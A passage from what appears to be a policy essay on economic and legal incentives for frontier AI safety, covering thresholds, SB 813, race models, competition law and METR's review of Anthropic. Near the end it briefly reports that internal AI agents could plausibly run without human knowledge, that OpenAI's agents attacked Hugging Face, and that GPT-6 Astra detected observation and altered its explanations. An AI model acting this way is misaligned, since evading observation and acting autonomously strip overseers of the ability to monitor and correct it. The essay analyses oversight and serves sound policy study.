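Suppose a company sells 10 million litres a year of a drink with 10.6 g of sugar per 100 ml, the middle value that Scarborough and colleagues found in the top band. At the 2026 rates, it would pay £2.78 million a year in levy. The table shows how much less levy it would pay if it cut the sugar in stages.

| Change in sugar per 100 ml | Sugar removed each year | Levy saved each year | Saving per kilogram of sugar |
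|---|---|---|---|
| From 10.6 g to 7.9 g | 270 tonnes | £0.70 million | £2.59 |
| From 7.9 g to 5.2 g | 270 tonnes | Nothing | Nothing |
| From 5.2 g to 4.9 g | 30 tonnes | £2.08 million | £69 |
| From 4.9 g to 2.2 g | 270 tonnes | Nothing | Nothing |

A company whose drink has 5.2 g of sugar has a strong financial reason to cut another 0.3 g. Even if the new recipe cost £500,000 to develop, the levy savings would cover it in about three months. Below 5 g, further cuts bring no more levy savings, although the next 270 tonnes of sugar are just as bad for people's teeth.

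A smooth charge would avoid these jumps. At £2.62 per kilogram of sugar, the maker of the original drink would pay the same £2.78 million, and each 270-tonne cut would save it about £0.7 million. But a smooth charge gives companies a much weaker incentive at any one sugar level, and no clear target.

Companies responded to the levy as the table predicts. In an Institute for Fiscal Studies report, *Assessing recent changes to the Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, Brogaard and Vyas (2026) found that drinks with 4.5–5 g of sugar rose from 2% of litres bought before the levy to 10% afterwards. The government has responded by lowering the threshold to 4.5 g, effective January 2028, after first proposing 4 g.

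Lowering the threshold may achieve little if companies again remove just enough sugar to fall below it. Brogaard and Vyas used a model of shoppers' choices to estimate the effect of the 2028 changes, which also bring milk drinks into the levy. If no company changes its recipes, sugar bought in soft drinks falls by about 2.1%, because higher prices push some people towards diet drinks. If makers of 65% of the affected products reformulate, starting with the products closest to a threshold, sugar bought falls by only 1.1%. Those companies remove a little sugar and escape the tax, so their customers no longer have a reason to switch. These figures depend on assumptions about how readily people change drinks, but they show how a small improvement that earns a full reward can do less good than no improvement.

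### The voluntary programme, and why drinks were easier

Food companies fell far short of their 20% sugar reduction target. *Sugar reduction* (2022), the final official assessment by the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities, reports that average sugar content fell by 3.5% in food sold in shops and, measured from 2017, by 0.2% in food sold in restaurants, cafés and takeaways. Sugar fell by 14.9% in breakfast cereals and 13.5% in yogurts, but by only 0.9% in chocolate.

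| | Soft drinks under the levy | Food in the voluntary programme | Packaged milk drinks in the voluntary programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Avoid the charge at 5 g and 8 g | 20% less sugar by 2020 | 20% less sugar by 2021 |
| Period measured | 2015–2020 | 2015–2020 | 2017–2020 |
| Change in average sugar content | −46% | −3.5% | −29.7% |

Hashem, Burt and colleagues (2024) compared the levy with the food programme in *Outcomes of sugar reduction policies* and concluded that sugar targets must be mandatory. Because every large drinks company faced the levy, none lost out by acting when its competitors did not. The food programme let less responsible companies do little or nothing. Some introduced versions with 30% less sugar alongside their usual products, then refused to cut the sugar in the originals because the new versions would have lost their selling point.

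The gap between 46% and 3.5% still overstates the levy's effect, because drinks are easier to reformulate than food. A drinks company can replace sugar with sweetener and change almost nothing else. *Current WHO recommendation to reduce free sugar intake from all sources*, a paper critical of sugar targets, points out that sugar in food also provides bulk, texture and colour and helps with preservation. Chocolate with half its sugar removed, for example, needs another ingredient to replace the lost bulk. *The sugar content of foods in the UK by category and company* suggests that yogurts and cereals may have improved most partly because they were technically easier to reformulate.

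Shoppers were also used to drinks with little sugar. Brogaard and Vyas found that drinks with less than 4.5 g of sugar made up 62% of litres bought before the levy. Companies therefore had proven recipes and willing customers, which makers of low-sugar biscuits mostly lacked.

Milk drinks are a better comparison for the soft drinks under the levy than food is. They were in the voluntary programme, yet their sugar content fell by 29.7% in three years, well beyond the 20% target. This suggests that much of the difference between soft drinks and food was due to the products rather than the levy. It does not show that a voluntary target is enough, because in 2018 the government had raised the possibility of extending the levy to milk drinks, and manufacturers may have cut sugar to avoid the levy or prepare for it.

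The comparison also cannot separate the effect of compulsion from the effect of graduated rates. The tiers gave companies a reason to change their recipes. A flat tax of 20p on every litre of soft drink would have been just as compulsory without giving them that reason.

The most useful lesson for AI may be how much the levy relied on a good measure. The government wanted to reduce sugar content, which companies already printed on the label and anyone with a laboratory can check. There is no comparable single measure of how dangerous an AI model is.

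### Thresholds in AI law

AI laws mostly use computing power as a substitute for measuring a model's safety, and California adds further duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Computing power is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of safety because two developers can train models with the same number of operations and very different safeguards. Better training methods also let developers get the same abilities from less computing power, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of capable models.

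Governor Newsom raised a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he complained that the bill set strict standards by model size without properly considering whether companies used the models in high-risk settings. In the EU, a developer can argue that a model above the threshold does not pose large-scale risks, and the Commission can apply the duties to a dangerous model below it.

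The leading developers have little reason to stay below any of these thresholds. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $500 million in revenue about every five and a half days. A smaller company might have more reason to. If California's extra duties cost it $10 million a year and it kept 20% of any extra revenue as profit, growing from $490 million to $510 million would add only $4 million in profit before paying for those duties. Growing to $600 million would add $22 million, so a fast-growing company would pay the extra cost. The incentive to stay small is therefore strongest just below the threshold, as it was for French firms with 49 employees.

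Nobody appears to have published evidence of an AI developer holding back its training or revenue for this reason. Outsiders would struggle to find such evidence because developers rarely disclose how much computing power they used.

A threshold based on test results would be closer to the sugar levy, since developers could lower their costs by making models safer. It would also invite the same response. If a law reduced fees for developers whose safeguards failed in fewer than 5% of testers' attempts to break them, a developer might tune its model until the figure was 4.9% and stop. Worse, it might train the model against that particular test and leave it just as easy to break in other ways. A drinks company has no equivalent option, because it can lower a drink's measured sugar content only by reducing the sugar in it.

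### SB 813 and the liability protection it lost

California came close to creating a safe harbour for AI developers. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025 to let state-approved private organisations certify AI models. The law firm Pillsbury described the original bill as a "certification shield", because a developer could use certification as an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim if the developer proves it.

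By May 2025 the shield had weakened to a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless a person suing over an injury proved otherwise, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Legislators later removed that presumption too, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), keeps very little legal protection. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor examined the system under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says the exact meaning of that phrase is unclear, but suggests that courts may count an audit in a company's favour.

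The difference could be worth a lot of money. Suppose a developer has a 40% chance of losing a $500 million claim, for an expected cost of $200 million. The chances in the table are guesses about how much each version might have helped.

| Version of SB 813 | Chance of losing with certification or an audit | Expected damages | Value to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bill, 2025: affirmative defence | 10% | $50 million | $150 million |
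| May 2025: presumption of reasonable care | 20% | $100 million | $100 million |
| As signed, 2026: relevant evidence | 38% | $190 million | $10 million |

On these figures, the signed law could still make a $5 million audit worthwhile for a developer, but it would not justify spending $50 million on safeguards to pass. A critical audit might also help someone suing the developer, so a developer that expects bad results has a reason not to commission one. Companies that expect to do well are the most likely to volunteer, which is another selection effect.

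SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk, but it does not require anyone to have an audit. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state if they check systems needed to comply with state law. According to Mondaq, an executive order moved the deadline for the criteria forward to May 2027. No such organisation has therefore been able to audit a developer yet, and SB 813 has had no measurable effect.

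There was a serious argument for the stronger versions, which would have given developers a large financial reason to let outsiders inspect their models even without a requirement from Congress. But protection from lawsuits also removes a reason to be careful, since a certified developer would pay less for the harm it caused. The protection is therefore worthwhile only if certification requires more care than developers already take to avoid lawsuits.

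Certification could easily require only paperwork. According to Mondaq, an auditor's report under AB 1405 must describe whether a company followed its own internal safety standards. A company with weak standards and tidy records could do well in such an audit. Auditors may also accept payment from the companies they assess. SB 813 forbids making the payment depend on the result, but a developer can still hire a more lenient auditor the following year.

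Specific rules are easier to enforce than broad principles, but they can go out of date and encourage a "box-ticking attitude", according to *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024). Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start with broad principles, supervise developers closely and make the rules more specific as knowledge improves. This approach suits a safe harbour badly, because developers cannot rely on legal protection unless they know in advance how to qualify for it.

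SB 813 may matter even less once Illinois requires yearly audits in 2028. California's agency must try to let companies reuse similar audits, so a large developer could receive California's small legal benefit for an audit it had to commission anyway.

### Insurance and public purchasing

No AI law in force requires frontier developers to carry insurance against catastrophic harm. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed such a requirement in 2024, along with extra damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of much worse ones. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more, as the nuclear industry's insurer does.

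Insurance works best for accidents that are frequent enough to price and small enough for insurers to cover. Insurers have decades of data on car crashes but none on AI catastrophes. A developer also cannot lose more than it owns. If it has $100 billion and could cause $1 trillion of damage, it has no financial reason to prevent the last $900 billion, and neither does an insurer that covers only the first $100 billion. Insurance could therefore improve protection against break-ins like the one at Hugging Face but do much less to prevent the worst cases.

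Governments already attach conditions to the AI they buy. A July 2025 order by President Trump told federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and political neutrality. Governments could require outside testing or strong security in the same way, but the contracts would have to be large to influence the leading developers. In 2025 the Pentagon offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That maximum is about 0.6% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the first half of 2026, though a contract may also matter for prestige or influence.

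| Incentive | Position in December 2026 | Observed effect on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Duties that grow with computing power or revenue | In force in the EU and California, from January 2027 in New York and Illinois | No evidence that developers stay below the thresholds |
| Charges that fall with safety | No frontier AI law includes one | None to observe |
| Legal benefit for meeting a standard | The EU's code makes compliance easier to show, and SB 813 awaits its auditors | No clear effect from the code, too early for SB 813 |
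| Public purchasing | US conditions cover neutrality and truthfulness | No known effect on catastrophic-risk safeguards |
| Insurance pricing | Proposed as a legal requirement | None to observe |
| Escalating penalties | EU powers since August 2026, New York and Illinois from January 2027 | No known fines |

### When releasing first is worth more

Even a well-designed reward fails if a developer can earn more by ignoring it. Suppose a developer has a model ready to release, and six more weeks of safety work would qualify the developer for three benefits: a safe harbour that saves $100 million in expected damages, a $10 million cut in its insurance premium, and a government contract that brings $60 million in profit. That package is more generous than anything now in force.

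Suppose also that the developer would earn $1.5 billion more in profit by launching before its main rival, and that waiting six weeks would cut its chance of launching first from 70% to 30%.

| | Release now | Wait six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected profit from launching first | $1,050 million | $450 million |
| Safe harbour | Nothing | $100 million |
| Lower insurance premium | Nothing | $10 million |
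| Government contract | Nothing | $60 million |
| Total | $1,050 million | $620 million |

Waiting costs the developer $600 million in expected profit and brings in $170 million, so it releases the model. The benefits of waiting would have to be about three and a half times as large to change this decision. Illinois's top fine of $3 million would make no difference, since it is 0.5% of what the developer gains by releasing first.

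The same package could change the developer's decision in a closer case. Suppose an early release also carries an extra 9% chance of an accident that would cost the developer $5 billion in lost customers and repairs. That adds $450 million to the value of waiting. Without the incentives, the developer would still release early, because $450 million is less than $600 million. The incentives raise the value of waiting to $620 million, so the developer waits. Modest incentives can therefore influence a developer that already has strong reasons to be careful, but they have almost no effect on one that doesn't.

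Saving safe developers time would address the problem more directly than giving them money, because rewards in the race models worked by making safe developers faster. If a government had to approve frontier models before release, it could review models more quickly for developers with good safety records. This is not possible under current AI laws, because developers do not have to wait for approval.

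The result also changes if the rival accepts the same offer and both companies wait six weeks. The developer then still has a 70% chance of launching first, so the benefits only have to make up for six weeks of delayed sales. If that delay costs $100 million in profit, a package worth $170 million is enough. But each company would have to believe that the other was waiting, and a developer that guessed wrong would lose far more than the incentive was worth.

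## How concentration and secrecy change the effect of each instrument

If two developers agree to wait, each needs to know that the other is waiting. Frontier AI companies are few enough that they could watch one another closely, but they hide most of what they do.

### A handful of close competitors

Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate progress at the frontier and that other companies will struggle to catch up. A broader group of leading developers would include Google, Meta and xAI, which also signed the White House accord. If Amodei is right, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

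A small group can keep an agreement more easily because each member has more to lose if it collapses. In a simplified version of the standard economic model of cartels, developers that agree to slow down share profits of 100 a month equally. One that secretly breaks the agreement takes the whole 100 until the others find out, and then they all compete so hard that nobody earns anything. Each month there is also a 5% chance that something else, such as a new technology, ends the agreement.

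With four developers, an honest developer earns 25 a month for an average of 20 months, or 500 in total. One that cheats can expect 452 if it goes undetected for five months, which is less than it would earn honestly, but 530 if it goes undetected for six.

| Number of developers | Honest developer's monthly profit | Cheating pays if it stays hidden for at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 14 months |
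| 4 | 25 | 6 months |
| 10 | 10 | 3 months |
| 20 | 5 | 2 months |

Two developers could therefore sustain an agreement even if each took a year to discover that the other was cheating, while 20 would have to catch a cheat almost immediately. The model's result depends on the others being able to punish a cheat later. If six months of secret work gave one company a permanent lead, the threat of tougher competition afterwards would not deter it from cheating.

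A single defector also does more damage in AI than in pollution control. If one of 150 equal-sized chemical companies breaks a promise to cut emissions, the other 149 still deliver more than 99% of the promised cut. But if four developers agree to delay a dangerous capability by six months and one of them trains on schedule, the capability arrives on time even though the other three waited.

Concentration also gives each developer more political influence, because each keeps a larger share of the gains from lobbying. Suppose a $50 million campaign would secure a change in the law worth $400 million to the industry. With four equal companies, each would gain $100 million, so any one of them would pay for the whole campaign. None would pay for it alone if there were 100 equal companies, because each would gain only $4 million.

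### Competition law and agreements to slow down

American competition law may forbid the agreements that would slow AI development the most. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of many joint projects against the harm to competition. But they treat some agreements between competitors, including price fixing and bare promises to restrict output, as illegal whatever their purpose.

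A court could treat a joint promise to slow down AI as a restriction on output. If it did, Holland & Knight think any safety justification would probably fail. The agreement's wording and structure would matter a great deal, because a court would view a promise to fund safety research together, with each company setting its own schedule, very differently from a promise to slow down together.

The table ranks four arrangements by legal risk, following the firm's analysis. The middle column is a rough judgement.

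| Arrangement | Likely effect on capability investment | Competition-law risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each company admits outside evaluators | Indirect | Low, because competitors don't have to coordinate |
| Companies fund safety research together but set their own schedules | Small | Moderate |
| Companies agree on tests that a model must pass before they develop it further | Possibly large | High |
| Companies agree to limit training or slow down together | Largest | Highest |

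The more coordination between developers affects investment, the greater the legal risk under competition law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research only partial protection. In his September essay, Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination would need government mediation or a waiver from competition law.

Competition law weakens voluntary commitments in particular. One company can delay a model on its own, as Anthropic did in November, but it can't ask its rivals to promise the same without legal risk. If Congress imposed the delay, the companies would be obeying a law rather than making an agreement with each other. Competition law also gives a developer that doesn't want to slow down a respectable excuse for refusing.

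A waiver would also be risky, because companies allowed to agree to release fewer models can charge more for the ones they have. Max von Thun, European director of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, warned in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

### Do the leaders want rules that only they can afford?

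Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, has repeatedly accused Anthropic of seeking it. In October 2025 he accused the company's co-founder Jack Clark of pursuing a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*).

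Sacks made a more specific argument against Amodei's November proposal. In an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan, he described audits and risk assessments as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and argued that small companies that adapt models for business customers could not absorb them.

A fixed cost takes up a much larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. The earlier estimate of $65 million a year for disclosure, audits and testing is about 0.2% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the first half of 2026, but it would be 13% for a company with revenue of $500 million. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's, could cost much more. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be an evaluator. That is $200 million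 a year, or 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue and 40% of the smaller company's. The smaller company would presumably need fewer evaluators, but probably not 65 times fewer, which is the reduction needed to bring its cost down to the same share of revenue as Anthropic's.

The usual reply is that size thresholds, like those in California's SB 53, exempt small companies. Last summer the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three plans targeted a small class of the most powerful models.

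Thresholds address most of Sacks's complaint about companies that customise small models. They don't help a challenger that builds a frontier model with a fraction of Anthropic's revenue, though that kind of challenger is the most likely to take the leaders' customers. Thresholds also leave out small models, which some safety advocates have long warned can be dangerous too, especially when people can download and customise them, according to Axios. A law can't fully satisfy both these advocates and Sacks.

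The effect on competition also depends on the rule. An audit costs the leader and the challenger similar amounts, so it favours the leader. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days could favour the challenger. It would apply to a developer with a much more capable model, usually the leader, and the challenger could catch up during the wait.

Commercial motives are hard to prove. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the companies have real safety concerns but also "commercial anxiety", and she found it suspicious that they asked for a slower pace just as cheap Chinese models were undercutting them. Albergotti, after years of covering companies' claims, concluded that Clark and Amodei weren't faking their concern.

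Anthropic's own lobbying gives mixed evidence about what rules it wants. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked bill that the company had drafted for Congress. Critics said the bill would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Their criticism suggests that Anthropic wanted weak rules, which is a different charge from wanting rules that only it could afford. By 30 November, Amodei opposed a broad override of state laws.

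In reply to critics, Amodei listed decisions that had disadvantaged Anthropic, including delaying Mythos and supporting SB 53 and chip export controls. The Mythos delay is the best example, because SB 53 placed little burden on the company and export controls also hold back its Chinese competitors.

Von Thun and Sacks both distrust the leading developers, but only Sacks treats the danger of capture as a reason to reject Amodei's plan. Von Thun thinks many of the companies' safety concerns are sincere and wants governments rather than the companies to set the rules, as the EU did in its AI Act. If the risks are real, his remedy makes more sense than Sacks's, because a self-interested company can still be right about them.

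### Chinese and openly released models

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. According to Tom's Hardware, a September report by Mozilla estimated that the leading closed American models were just over four months ahead of open-weight competitors, many of which are Chinese. This fits Amodei's statement that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Both figures are rough, and a comparison of released models leaves out those that companies have not released.

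A four-month lead limits how long American developers can slow down alone. On the earlier assumptions about a 90-day wait, the lead would last about three to eight generations of models. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because followers learn partly from leaders. They can train their models on a better model's answers (distillation), so when leaders slow down, followers have less to copy.

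Open release also weakens enforcement. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the market, but it can't delete copies people have already downloaded. Users can also remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Catherine Flick, a professor at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that this lets the model answer questions it would previously have refused, but doesn't make it more capable. A charge that fell when a model passed safety tests would therefore reward safeguards that users could remove soon after release.

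Chinese reactions to calls for a slowdown have been mixed. According to Alberto, the state-run Global Times called Amodei's September essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. But Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has set up a team to study the risks of increasingly capable systems. A Chinese developer could refuse an American pledge and still take some of the same precautions.

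The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a model of this problem by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. Two players race for an advantage, and the outcome depends on:

- the gap in capability between them;
- how much the winner gains;
- how costly it would be to lose control of the AI;
- how uncertain they are that the prize exists.

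There are four possible outcomes: both players pause, both race, both want to pause but fear being exploited, or the leader pauses while the follower races to catch up.

The commentary places Amodei's September essay in the last category because the essay assumes that China won't stop and relies on chip controls to hold it back. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to believe a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought, and cutting its chip supply doesn't change that belief. On this view, the United States might achieve more by giving China evidence from American accidents, an option the essay mentions in one sentence. Chip controls could still delay China in practice, since a follower with fewer chips will take longer to catch up even if it wants to race just as much.

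### What outsiders can't see

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not detect tests from a distance. Later treaties limited missiles, which satellites can count. The New Indian Express points out that nobody can count self-improving AI in the same way, because a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

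Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. To enforce this ban, a government would also have to know what companies were training before they released it.

Most of what the public knows about these hidden activities concerns Anthropic.

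| Usually hidden | What has come out | How |
|---|---|---|
| Training plans | Anthropic postponed its next large training run from November to January | Amodei announced it |
| Unreleased models | Anthropic finished training three between July and October | METR's November report |
| Internal deployment | Staff with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive | The same report |
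| Safety budgets | Safety took about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in one week | Anthropic published it |

The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the training dates and the staff's estimate. In all four cases, Anthropic either published the information or let METR see it. The company that reveals the most can easily look the most dangerous, which gives its competitors a reason to reveal less.

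### How secrecy weakens each instrument

A broken pledge damages a company's reputation only if someone finds out. In the four-developer example, the agreement survives only if the developers can discover cheating within about five months. METR's report of 5 November described a model that Anthropic had finished training in July, roughly four months earlier. Competitors may learn about a rival's work sooner from staff they hire, but a four-month delay in discovering cheating would leave little margin.

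Secrecy also hurts honest developers, because a company that has slowed down can't easily prove it. Its rivals may assume it is still racing and keep racing themselves.

Disclosure laws have a different weakness because the developer writes the disclosure. In a public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it was more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible.

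METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than two" was therefore accurate on that measure, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A regulator would struggle to punish a true but misleading statement, and without the private version it would have no reason to suspect that the statement was misleading.

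Graduated rules need figures that only the developer has. Suppose a law gave a discount to companies that devoted at least 10% of their computing to safety. Anthropic would qualify under its figure of 12% but not under its figure of 6%, because the two are percentages of different totals. It could therefore qualify by choosing the more favorable total, without changing how it uses its computing. A regulator would have to define the total and then check the company's usage records.

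Thresholds based on computing power can also miss a change in a developer's pace, even when its figures are honest. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, so a law that counts training operations would have missed it.

### METR's review of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with an effort equal to about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

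METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

An earlier Anthropic document, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said its figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

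METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers rather than replacing them. It gave little weight to the staff's claim of a twelvefold rise in productivity because the claim came from quick, informal polls, and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

The doubling is uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. That last figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models. If the index rose by 10 points a year before and 19 now, progress is 1.9 times as fast, but only 1.4 times as fast if the earlier rise was really 13.6 points. The index also favours tasks that a computer can grade, so progress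 on messier work may have been slower.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Under the terms of the review, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could reveal that Anthropic had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". His argument gets some support from the race model in which teams take more risks once they know each other's capabilities. The argument is also convenient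 for a company with trade secrets, and METR had no power to overrule it.

### Whether access changes decisions

Amodei wants evaluators to work inside companies permanently, and Holland & Knight note that he compares them to bank supervisors. METR's review is the best available test of what such embedded evaluators could achieve, although it was not part of Anthropic's commitment to them and, McCandlish said, had begun well before that commitment.

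The review clearly improved what the public knows. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's policy appeared to have been crossed.

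It is harder to say whether the review changed an investment or release decision. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay 25 days after METR published its findings, which could have contributed. But Amodei had called for a slower pace in September, halfway through the review, and he presented the delay as the company's own choice. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing the date it decided on the delay.

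Earlier reviews also had a clearer effect on the quality of documents than on decisions. In February, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

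Between March and June, METR also examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without human knowledge (*Progress Report*, 2026). In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR had not warned about that particular danger, but the sequence shows that evaluators can identify a serious risk without getting a company to contain it in time. METR lacks the backing that nuclear peer reviewers had from a regulator that could close a plant.

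The evaluators' independence is another concern. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies, though they give it free use of their models. The American Conservative objects that some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk reports is some evidence against favouritism. But a finding that the company was improving its models twice as fast is unlikely to have hurt its share offering two weeks later. Accenture has a more ordinary conflict of interest, since Anthropic pays it and could presumably replace it with a more lenient evaluator.

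So few organisations do this work that ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* refers to METR's "monopoly on trust". If METR makes a mistake or loses a company's cooperation, nobody else may be able to correct it. The cost of a second reviewer would be modest, since two and a half people at each of five developers is fewer than 13 people, although permanent oversight would need more.

Employees can reveal things that a company would remove from an evaluator's report. In late November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed parts of the report in his essay a few days later. But journalists can't inspect training records, so accounts like these are most useful when a regulator or auditor can follow them up.

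Legal protection for whistleblowers probably matters more in AI than in most industries because there are so few employers. An engineer who reports one frontier developer has only a few others to apply to, and they may not want to hire someone who reported a competitor. Employees who own shares have another reason not to report, since they lose money if their report makes the share price fall.

Greater access won't help much if a model behaves differently when someone tests it. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra had begun to detect when researchers were watching it and to alter its explanations. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) distinguishes this from ordinary commercial secrecy. A court can order a company to open its files, but even complete files may not reveal how such a model would behave when it detects no observer. Rost offers this as a hypothesis,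 based on one analyst's ratings of six cases. If it is right, embedded evaluators could check a developer's spending, training dates and internal deployment fairly reliably, but they would need better tests before they could vouch for the model.
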